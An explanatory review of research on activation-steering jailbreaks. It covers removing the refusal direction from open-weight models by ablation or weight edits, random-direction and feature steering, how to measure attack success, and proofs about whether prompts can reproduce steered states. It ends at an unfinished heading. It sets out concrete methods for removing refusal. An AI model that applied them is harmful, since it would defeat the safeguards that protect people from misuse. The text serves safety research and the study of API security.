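# Activation-steering jailbreaks: whether they transfer to closed frontier models, and what they mean for API safety and open-weight release

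## Activation steering, refusal and levels of access

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by editing the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. Researchers use it to study how models represent ideas such as truth, sentiment or humour. It also works as a jailbreak, which is any technique that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

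Steering can largely switch off refusal in an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, inspect and change. Many of the most capable commercial models are closed, so outsiders can reach them only through the developer's product or its API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model). Users of a closed model send text and get text back, but cannot edit anything in between. Researchers therefore disagree about what can be inferred about closed models from steering results on open ones. This affects how far developers can rely on an API as a safeguard, and what they give up when they publish a model's weights.

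### The residual stream

Most current chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is simply a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other tokens. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that if h is the vector entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

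h′ = h + Attn(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and starts again for the next one.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a steering change at one layer passes on to all the layers after it.

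The individual numbers in the stream may not mean anything by themselves, so researchers look for directions, which are particular mixtures of the numbers. A common working assumption is that a concept can correspond to one direction, and that the stream points further in that direction when the concept is stronger. Researchers measure this with the dot product of the stream and the direction, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and treat it as a useful approximation, since there are well-documented cases where it fails.

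### Refusal, and what steering does to it

Refusal is a product of training. Developers fine-tune a chat model to follow instructions, and they also fine-tune it to decline harmful ones. Nothing in this process installs a separate switch or a list of forbidden topics. The refusal comes out of the same layers, and the same residual stream, as every other reply. (A commercial service may also run separate classifiers that screen what goes in and out. Steering the model does nothing to those.)

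Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the trace that this training leaves. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations (the contents of the residual stream) within each set, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

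Averaging removes most of what is specific to any single request, and the subtraction leaves the difference between the two groups. The length of the vector r is the distance between the group averages, and its direction is the way they differ. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ ("r-hat"), a vector of length one with the same direction. r̂ is the refusal direction under the difference-in-means definition.

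There are two edits to make with it. Adding r to the stream pushes a harmless request towards the harmful average, and the model tends to refuse it. Directional ablation goes the other way and deletes whatever part of an activation x lies along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

For example, in three dimensions, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (3, 4, 2). The dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 5, so the activation points fairly strongly in the refusal direction. Multiplying r̂ by 5 gives (3, 4, 0), and subtracting that from x leaves x′ = (0, 0, 2), whose dot product with r̂ is zero. The third number, which had nothing to do with refusal, is unchanged. Ablation would not change an activation such as (4, −3, 2), whose dot product with r̂ is already zero. This helps explain why ablation can remove refusal while leaving much else in place.

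Anyone who holds the weights can make the edit permanent by removing the r̂ component from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ablating r̂ at run time. This kind of weight edit is popularly called abliteration.

A successful edit is good evidence that the direction causally influences refusal in that model. It is weaker evidence about how refusal works, and it does not establish that the direction is the model's refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only structure that does, or capture everything the model represents about refusing. Steering can also disturb several features at once and affect refusal indirectly. By itself, a successful edit in one model is not evidence about a different model.

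### Who can do what

Whether activation steering is a practical threat depends on what access a person has to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows its terms for levels of access from software security. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust weights). Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper includes fine-tuning in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places it between black-box access and holding the weights. Because the labels vary, it is easier to describe access by what a person can do with the model.

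| Who | Send text, read replies | See token probabilities | Fine-tune | Edit activations or weights directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a text-only API | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer with extra API features | Yes | On some services | On some services | No |
| Anyone holding open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief of closed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

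Only people in the last three rows can steer. The customer with extra features is harder to classify. Token probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and architecture (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*), but they don't let the customer insert a vector. Fine-tuning through an API, however, changes the weights, even though the customer never sees them. It therefore belongs with steering in the wider class of model tampering, which covers any attack that changes weights or activations.

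Someone who downloads open weights runs the model on their own machines and can leave out the provider's filters and system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider puts before the conversation). Someone who stole closed weights could do the same. The developer has the same control, but also knows what the model was trained on and often has a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests.

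Outside evaluators do not fit neatly into any row. Charnock and colleagues report that developers usually give evaluators black-box access, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. But a developer could let them run white-box tests through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying the parameters. Short of stealing the parameters, this is the main way for an outsider to find out what steering does to a closed model.

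### Three meanings of "transfer"

People who ask whether steering jailbreaks transfer to closed models may be asking any of three questions, and a "no" to one doesn't settle the others. The first is about vector transfer, which is whether a steering vector found on one model has the same effect inside another. The second is about prompt transfer, which is whether text found with the help of one model's internals also works on another model. The third is about shared weakness, which is whether two models have the same underlying flaw, whether or not any particular attack carries over.

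Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate a model's whole residual stream, adjusting every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Two models can therefore behave identically while storing the same information along different directions. For example, a twin of the toy model might put the third number first, so that the activation (3, 4, 2) becomes (2, 3, 4) and the refusal direction becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is still 5, so the twin refuses just as before. But the first model's refusal vector doesn't transfer. Ablating that direction in the twin gives (−0.16, 0.12, 4), which leaves about 3.3 of the original 5 units of refusal and changes the unrelated number from 2 to −0.16. Prompts still transfer perfectly, because the twins give identical outputs for identical inputs, so any text that gets past one gets past the other.

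Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove the general version for two simple networks that compute the same function. An attack on the input harms both equally, but an attack on the internal representation transfers fully only if the two representations line up in the right way. If they differ by a random rotation, the share of the effect that transfers averages zero, and its typical size shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, to roughly 1.2 per cent at 4,096 dimensions. Two real models trained on similar text may well line up better than chance, so vector transfer between them remains possible, but the proof shows that it should not be assumed.

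The twins also share a weakness, since each has a single direction that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a similar weakness in each of 13 real open-weight chat models. They used the same method each time, but had to compute the direction separately for each model.

Prompt transfer can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's internals. For example, a filter on a closed service may block a prompt that was developed on an open model. The closed model behind the filter might still stop refusing if its developer ablated one direction in its activations. In that case, it shares the open model's weakness, and anyone who stole its weights could exploit it.

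A jailbreak prompt could work on both an open model and a closed one even if they do not share a weakness. For example, a developer might train a closed model whose refusal does not depend on any single direction. The prompt could weaken the refusal direction in the open model, and work on the closed model because its training data did not cover prompts of that kind.

These distinctions correspond to levels of access. A text-only user of a closed model can only try prompts. They cannot insert a vector from an open model, even if it would work perfectly inside the closed one. Testing directly for a shared weakness requires white-box access to both models, and for a closed model, generally only the developer and people it authorizes have that access.

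### Attack success rate

Most of the evidence on these questions comes as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under attack, as scored by a stated judge. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a person. These judges measure different things. A phrase list checks only for wording typical of a refusal. Some classifiers check whether the text is unsafe, and others check whether it does what the request asked for. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, a phrase list may count the attack as a success even though a human reader sees no possible harm in the reply.

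Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical outputs to eight automated judges to measure how much their scores differed. Refusal-direction ablation scored from 66 to 92 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and from 66 to 97 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, depending on the judge. There are no human labels for these outputs, so it isn't clear which figure is most accurate. The phrase list was among the stricter judges, perhaps because it includes ordinary words such as "never" and "cannot" that can easily appear in a compliant reply.

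In other settings, a phrase list counts far too many attacks as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report one type of attack that scored 96.0 per cent by keyword matching and 2.7 per cent under a judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. They read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request. Using the same judge for every attack does not fully solve this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that attacks which work by confusing a model may produce more of the muddled replies that judges wrongly count as successes, which would inflate the scores of those attacks relative to others.

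Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1 per cent chance per try becomes about 60 per cent over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, without any attack, and the stricter judge counted half of the requests as answered at least once.

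Small differences between published rates therefore mean little, but large ones can remain when the judge changes. With each of the eight judges Wan and colleagues compared, refusal-direction ablation scored at least 58 percentage points higher than a text-based attack on the same two models. Part of that gap may be because they ran the text attack with less computation than its original version used.

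## Steering experiments on open-weight models

Most research on steering as a jailbreak builds on experiments that Arditi and colleagues ran on 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Later studies have mostly confirmed that steering can remove refusal, but they have complicated the explanation of how it does so.

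### Removing and adding the refusal direction

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of misuse, including fraud, malware and harassment. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the models refused less often and began to produce text that Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. When they instead added the refusal direction, the models refused 100 harmless instructions that they normally follow. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

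The second test helps rule out the possibility that ablation stops a model refusing simply by damaging it, since damage would not explain why adding the same vector produces fluent refusals of harmless requests. But the effect of adding the vector varied a lot between models. When choosing a vector for each model, the researchers estimated the chance of refusal from the first word of the reply. Adding the chosen vector took the typical odds of refusing a harmless request to about 2,000 to one in favor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but only about 1.1 to one in the 70-billion-parameter version.

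The researchers also reported exact attack success rates for six of the models on a second benchmark, HarmBench. They used the permanent weight edit, put 159 harmful requests to each model, and had a trained classifier judge the responses. The table gives these rates in per cent. The unedited models had their default system prompts.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
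|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edit worked on Qwen with or without the default system prompt, but on Llama 2 the default prompt blocked most of its effect. With that prompt in place, a text attack tailored to each request succeeded on Llama 2 28 to 36 per cent of the time, more often than the weight edit. Llama 2 seems to be more responsive to system prompts in general. Its default prompt contains explicit safety instructions and Qwen's does not, but when the researchers gave the Llama 2 prompt to the edited 7B and 14B Qwen models, success fell only slightly, to 75.5 and 78.0 per cent. An edited Llama 2 model can apparently still refuse harmful requests when instructed to, so the edit does not remove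 everything that can produce a refusal. This offers little protection in practice, because anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt.

The edit barely lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests. The 70B Llama 3 model fell from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the other changes were also too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was the 7B Qwen model, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 per cent on GSM8K. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model without its safety training might be expected to answer differently.

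These results are good evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability in the models tested. The estimate of side effects is somewhat biased, because the selection procedure discarded any direction that noticeably changed a model's replies to harmless requests. But someone trying to remove refusal would also pick the direction that did the least damage, so the filtered results are the relevant ones for that purpose. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70B model costs less than $5 in computing.

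### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues did not claim that the direction they found was a model's entire refusal mechanism. They called their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction, and said that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is missing information, calls for an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as if it had a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected examples of 11 kinds of refusal and computed a separate direction for each in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

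They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling each to length one. A value of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In the Gemma model, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. To see what this implies for ablation, take a signal that lies entirely along a second direction ŝ, and let c be its cosine similarity with r̂. Ablating r̂ leaves

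(ŝ − c r̂)·ŝ = 1 − c²

of the original signal. For similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, that is between 84 and 64 per cent. Ablating the direction for one kind of refusal could therefore leave most of the signal for another kind.

Joad and colleagues then tried steering with each direction. When they pushed the models towards refusal, the choice of direction made little difference to refusal rates. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and in Gemma both reached at least 92 per cent with every direction. Rates this high could hide differences between directions, but the two rates also rose together at weaker steering strengths. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. Some led to refusals on the grounds that the model was not human, while others led to refusals that cited the law or a lack of understanding.

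Ablation gave a less uniform result. On a test pool of refused requests, ablating a direction computed from one safety dataset turned only 1.8 to 14.1 per cent of the refusals into answers, depending on the model. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal turned 69.5 to 87.1 per cent. The exact numbers need some caution because, elsewhere in the same paper, ablating the safety direction sharply reduces safety refusals and leaves mainly the other kinds, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 1.8 per cent.

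However, the mixed direction is still a single direction, so one well-chosen edit still removes most refusal from an open model. These results therefore change little for someone who wants to remove refusal. They matter more for explaining how refusal works, because they suggest that it has several parts.

Joad and colleagues looked for those parts using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers found a core of features that all 11 kinds of refusal share, and many others that appear in only one or a few. This would explain how the refusal directions can differ and still have similar effects.

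Two other groups have revised the single-direction account in different ways, as Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, summarize. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that refusal is governed by "concept cones". A cone is the set of all directions that one can build by adding together several basic directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in any non-negative amounts:

r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

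On this account, the single direction from the original experiments is one of a larger set of directions. Removing it could leave others that can still produce refusals.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and a different one for refusal, in the tokens that follow it. Their experiments indicate that jailbreaks can separate the two, so a model might represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. If so, steering away refusal may not remove the model's information about harm, and a developer might still detect it with an activation probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations).

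### Random directions and unrelated concepts

The experiments above used directions chosen for their connection to refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*The Rogue Scalpel*, 2025) tested whether that connection is necessary by adding random directions to the activations of several open models and measuring how often the models complied with the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any particular refusal direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Even so, steering with random directions produced harmful replies 17 per cent of the time in an 8B Llama 3 model and 10 per cent of the time in a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, averaged over 1,000 directions and all 100 requests. Across models and requests, compliance rose from zero to between 2 and 27 per cent.

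The judge had instructions to count incoherent text as safe, so these replies were not just gibberish. But the steering vectors were large, at twice the average length of the activations in the Llama model and one and a half times in the Qwen model. The result is probably evidence that refusal is fragile under large perturbations. It does not show that a small perturbation in any direction will remove it.

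Korznikov and colleagues also steered an 8B Llama 3.1 model with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. Harmful compliance averaged 11 per cent. Under matched conditions on a single request, features did 2 to 4 percentage points better than random directions. Some of the most effective features had harmless labels. One labelled "brand identity" worked on 49 of the 100 requests, more than any other. Selecting the best of 1,000 features after the fact overstates how effective that feature is, but 668 of them worked on at least five requests. There was little pattern in which requests a feature unlocked, so a developer could not easily list the dangerous features to block.

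Combining random directions that had worked on one request gave a stronger attack. It raised compliance on the remaining requests about fourfold on average, though results varied widely between models. Compliance rose from 5.7 to 63.4 per cent in a 7B Falcon model and reached 50.4 per cent in a 70B Llama 3 model, but the method worked poorly on a 32B Qwen model.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a public API that let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B by choosing features. Korznikov and colleagues used it to obtain harmful replies with the "brand identity" feature and the service's default settings, without needing the weights. Most commercial APIs do not offer steering, but a provider that adds it gives customers a capability otherwise limited to people who have the weights, so keeping the weights secret would not be enough to prevent these jailbreaks.

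### When steering is meant to be harmless

Developers have ordinary reasons to steer a model, such as making it more truthful or less inclined to flatter. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how such steering affects refusal in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and a 7B model each from Llama 2 and Gemma. The steering vectors were for traits such as sycophancy, openness and "self-awareness", and came from pairs of multiple-choice answers not directly related to refusal.

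The most extreme case was the 14B Qwen model, which gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of the JailbreakBench requests without steering. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42 per cent, and adding a simple, ready-made jailbreak template raised it to 80 per cent. This case is not typical, as steering without a template usually changed the success rate by less than 15 points in either direction. The 80 per cent also includes the template's own effect. The paper attributes an increase of at most 57 points to steering in any model, which suggests that the template alone succeeded on at least 23 per cent of requests.

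Some vectors made the models safer, and lowered success by as much as 50 points. To explain the difference, Li and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction and fitted a line to the results for each vector v:

change in success rate per unit of steering = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂)

Under one of the jailbreak templates, steering vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful in five of the six models, and vectors that pointed along it made them less successful (γ₁ was strongly negative). In those five models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in how vectors affected jailbreak success. It explained almost none in the smallest model, a 3B Qwen.

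Overlap with the refusal direction is a good predictor of which vectors are dangerous, but removing it leaves most of the effect. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from each vector before steering, the average shift in success rate shrank by only 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models. They suggest the effect may persist because refusal involves more directions than the one they removed, as the work on cones implies, or because later layers rebuild the missing part.

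The same paper describes larger models as more vulnerable to this problem, but the evidence is mixed. Within the Qwen family, γ₁ becomes steeper with size, but the average shift in success rate does not always increase. Without a template, the shift was 3.7 points in the 3B model and 2.2 in the 32B model. With one template, it peaked at 20.6 points in the 14B model and then dropped to 12.7. It rose at every step only with the other template. Four sizes from one family are too few to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

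Steering can also target refusal itself for a benign purpose. Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce these refusals while preserving refusals of harmful requests, using five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The next table gives safety scores out of 100 on harmful requests, first alone and then with jailbreak text in front. Changes are shown as ranges across the five methods.

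| Model | Plain requests, before steering | Change | With jailbreak text, before steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

The steered models stayed about as safe as before on plain harmful requests, with some modest losses. With jailbreak text, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and steering method. One method first removes any overlap between the steering vector and the direction for genuine refusals, but safety still fell by 9 to 25 points. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests could have concluded that the steering was safe.

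This is relevant to closed models because their developers can steer them too. A provider that steers its model to reduce needless refusals might also make text jailbreaks easier for users who can't access the activations. Goyal and Daumé show that this can happen in small open models. Whether it happens in a commercial service depends on what the provider does and how it tests the result.

### How far the results extend

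Four of these studies rely on JailbreakBench, so much of the evidence comes from the same 100 requests. The studies also use different automatic judges, so their rates are not directly comparable.

The main success rates don't measure whether harmful answers are accurate. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma model for bomb-making instructions, it described something close to a bath bomb. The reply contained none of the refusal phrases on their list, and their safety classifier correctly labeled it safe. A classifier may be less reliable when an answer sounds dangerous but is technically wrong. The capability tests don't measure the accuracy of harmful answers either, because they use ordinary questions that the model would have answered without editing. An edited model that keeps its score in school mathematics has probably kept its other knowledge too, but these experiments didn't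 measure that.

The range of models is also limited. The largest has 72 billion parameters, and most of the work after Arditi and colleagues used models of 2 to 14 billion. None of the five steering studies tested a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, or a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Either design could plausibly change the result. A reasoning model, for example, has more chances to switch to refusing after it has started to comply.

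The 13 successes in 13 models are limited evidence about chat models in general, because models from one family share much of their design and training. If the 13 were independent random draws from all chat models, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that the same edit works on at least 79 per cent of them (0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.79). Counting the five families as five draws lowers the figure to 55 per cent. Neither figure applies to closed models, because the sample did not include any. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for the best proprietary systems. A closed developer may have trained refusal in much the same way as the makers of Llama and Qwen, in which case a similar edit would probably work on its model. But it may also have found a way to make refusal harder to remove, and steering experiments on Llama or Qwen would not reveal that.

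## Mathematical arguments on whether a prompt can do what steering does

Outsiders cannot run steering experiments on closed models, but a proof about transformers in general would apply to those models too. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) offer such a proof in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They prove that, almost certainly, no ordinary prompt can put a given model into the same internal state that steering produces in that model. They conclude that switching off a model's refusals by steering does not by itself show that users could do the same with text.

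The proof concerns exact equality between internal states, a much stricter condition than similar behaviour. Its implications for closed services depend on that difference.

### Why some internal states have no prompt

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. At any given layer, each prompt produces one activation vector at its last token. The space of possible vectors is continuous, so prompts can reach only isolated points in it. In mathematical terms, the function from prompts to activations is not surjective. Mishra and colleagues ask whether steering moves activations to points that no prompt can reach.

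They build on a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Let θ stand for all of a model's parameters and r(s; θ) for the last-token activation on prompt s. For two prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two activations, and it is zero only if they are identical. Every component of a standard transformer is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the squared distance is a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters at which the two prompts give different activations, which proves that they differ at almost every setting.

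Developers start training from random parameters, and the chance that these fall in a set with no volume is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that training can reshape the distribution of parameters but cannot squeeze it into such a set. "Almost surely" therefore means with probability one over the random starting parameters. Exceptions exist, but someone would have to build them deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors.

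The researchers also directly compared the activations from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches in any of the models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the closest pair in the final layer was 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for a match.

### Three theorems about steering vectors

The argument for a random steering vector is the easiest to follow. Suppose someone adds a vector v to the activation from prompt s. The result equals the natural activation from another prompt s′ only if

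v = r(s′; θ) − r(s; θ)

Each s′ has one such vector, so there are only finitely many. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The first theorem extends this result to steering at every token position, where changes at earlier tokens can affect later ones.

The second theorem rules out the possibility that the usual difference-in-means steering vector lines up with the gaps between the model's activations. This is conceivable because the vector is computed from those activations rather than chosen at random. The vector is an average of some activations minus an average of others, so both it and the distance between the steered activation and any natural one are real-analytic functions of the parameters. Mishra and colleagues then find parameter settings at which that distance is not zero, and the rest of the proof is as before.

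This theorem requires at least two prompts in each set used to compute the vector. It also assumes that the prompts are not all the same length, and that there is no position at which every prompt in a set has the same token. Mishra and colleagues write that these conditions hold for all practical sets. Read literally, the last condition often fails, because chat models normally receive every request wrapped in the same marker tokens. The gap is probably repairable, since markers that appear in both sets tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The theorem also covers only the addition of a fixed vector, whereas directional ablation removes a different amount from each activation. Similar reasoning probably applies to ablation, because an ablated activation has a dot product of exactly zero with the refusal direction, and a prompt would have to produce exactly zero to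 match it.

In the third theorem, an attacker chooses the vector to force a match with some other prompt at one token. The two runs still almost surely differ at the next token, because matching there too would require the same vector to equal a second, unrelated difference.

An attacker who could add a different vector at each token would not face this problem, and could copy the activations from any prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting in the same way, writing the effect of an added prompt as a separate change to the activation of each response token. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates can replicate a prompt's effect. Someone with full white-box access can therefore do whatever a prompt can do, and the dispute is only about whether a prompt can do whatever steering can do.

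### What exact equality leaves open

The theorems apply to a steering vector of any size. Even a vector too small to change a single word of any reply would almost surely produce an activation that matches no prompt. So even if no prompt can reproduce a steered activation, a prompt may still produce the same behavior.

If "doing the same thing" required exact equality, no prompt could do what another prompt does. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that two requests that differ only by a comma almost surely produce different internal states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output probabilities, which would make those differ too. Under this standard, two jailbreak prompts that obtained the same harmful answer would count as doing different things.

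The theorems show that no prompt puts the model in exactly the internal state that steering does. But a user who wants a harmful answer needs only a prompt that leads to some state that produces one, and whole regions of internal states produce such answers. For example, suppose the model always picks its highest-scoring token, and that token leads the next by 2 points. Any change to the activation that shifts every score by less than 1 point leaves the choice unchanged. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that large classes of different steering interventions produce indistinguishable behaviour.

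Mishra and colleagues sometimes conflate activation states with behaviour in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. In the abstract in the conference listing, they ask whether prompts can realize "steered activation states", which is what the theorems address. In a later version, they ask about "steered behavior" instead, and they claim in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The proof does not support that claim, but it is consistent with their more modest point elsewhere in the paper that success with steering does not imply success with prompts.

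Another complication is that real computers store numbers with limited precision. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, 16 bits per number and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, at most 2^65,536 different activation vectors are possible at one position. There are about 2^67,900 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a last-token activation. Neither the original theorem nor its extension to steering can hold without exception in such a model. Counting alone therefore no longer shows that the probability of a match is zero, although this does not establish that a prompt reaches any particular steered state, or that anyone could find such a prompt.

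Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover quantized models, which store numbers at reduced precision to save memory. They also leave open whether prompts can come close to steered states without matching them. For a closed service, the second question matters more.

### Tests on three small models

Unlike the theorems, the experiments provide some evidence about distance. Mishra and colleagues tested chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

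To look for matching prompts, they used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. A transformer's activation at one token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SipIt can recover the prompt one token at a time. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. A prompt of T tokens requires at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, rather than one trial for every possible prompt. The method tolerates noise as long as the error at each step is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate activations.

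SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. The steered activations were well away from every candidate, so the failures were not near-matches rejected by an exact test. If steering had changed the activations only negligibly, they would have stayed within the tolerance and SipIt would have returned the original prompt.

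This result is convincing for prompts that line up with the steered one from the first token. Nothing comes before that token, so the search covers every natural state at that position. But a jailbreak doesn't have to match the first token. A user could put other text ahead of the request, and then the model's state when it begins to reply is what matters.

When the researchers forced SipIt to choose the nearest token at each position, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, even under strong steering. The unsteered model then responded to that prompt as usual. The researchers infer that steering causes a shift that no other prompt reproduces. The result suggests that steering doesn't make a request look like another request of the same length, but it is weaker evidence about longer prompts, which the search did not include.

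A second experiment allowed longer prompts. Models can learn from examples in their input (in-context learning), and enough examples of compliance can weaken refusal. Mishra and colleagues placed 1 to 64 examples before each harmful request and measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones, over the same request and reply.

In the Llama model, 32 or 64 examples raised the attack success rate, but the activations were closest to the steered states with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. The distance also rose in the other two models, but only slightly. The researchers conclude that examples and steering bypass refusal through different internal mechanisms.

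That may be true, but total distance is a poor test of it, because sixty-four examples also change much else in the activations, such as how they represent the conversation's topic and format. In the earlier example, ablation changes the activation (3, 4, 2) to (0, 0, 2), a distance of 5. If a prompt produced the activation (0, 0, 9), it would be 7 away from the ablated state, further than the original activation, even though its dot product with the refusal direction would also be zero. Testing whether examples suppress the same signal as steering would require measuring that signal separately.

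Whichever route the examples take, they weakened refusal, which is evidence that text can produce a similar outcome to steering without reproducing its internal state. A smaller test supports the same conclusion. When the prompt contained a steered reply and told the Llama model to copy it, the model did so word for word, but its activations still did not match those produced by steering. The copy revealed nothing new, so this was not a useful attack. Mishra and colleagues present the test as support for their theorem, which it is, but it also shows directly that identical text can come from different internal states.

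The researchers also tried other ways of finding a prompt, including an automated optimizer, and none reproduced the steered activations. A Llama model quantized to 4 bits per number gave similar results to the original. All of these tests used very few prompts, and nearly all used very small models, because searching a whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation. The researchers note that failing to find a prompt does not prove that none exists.

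### A model that resisted one attack but not the other

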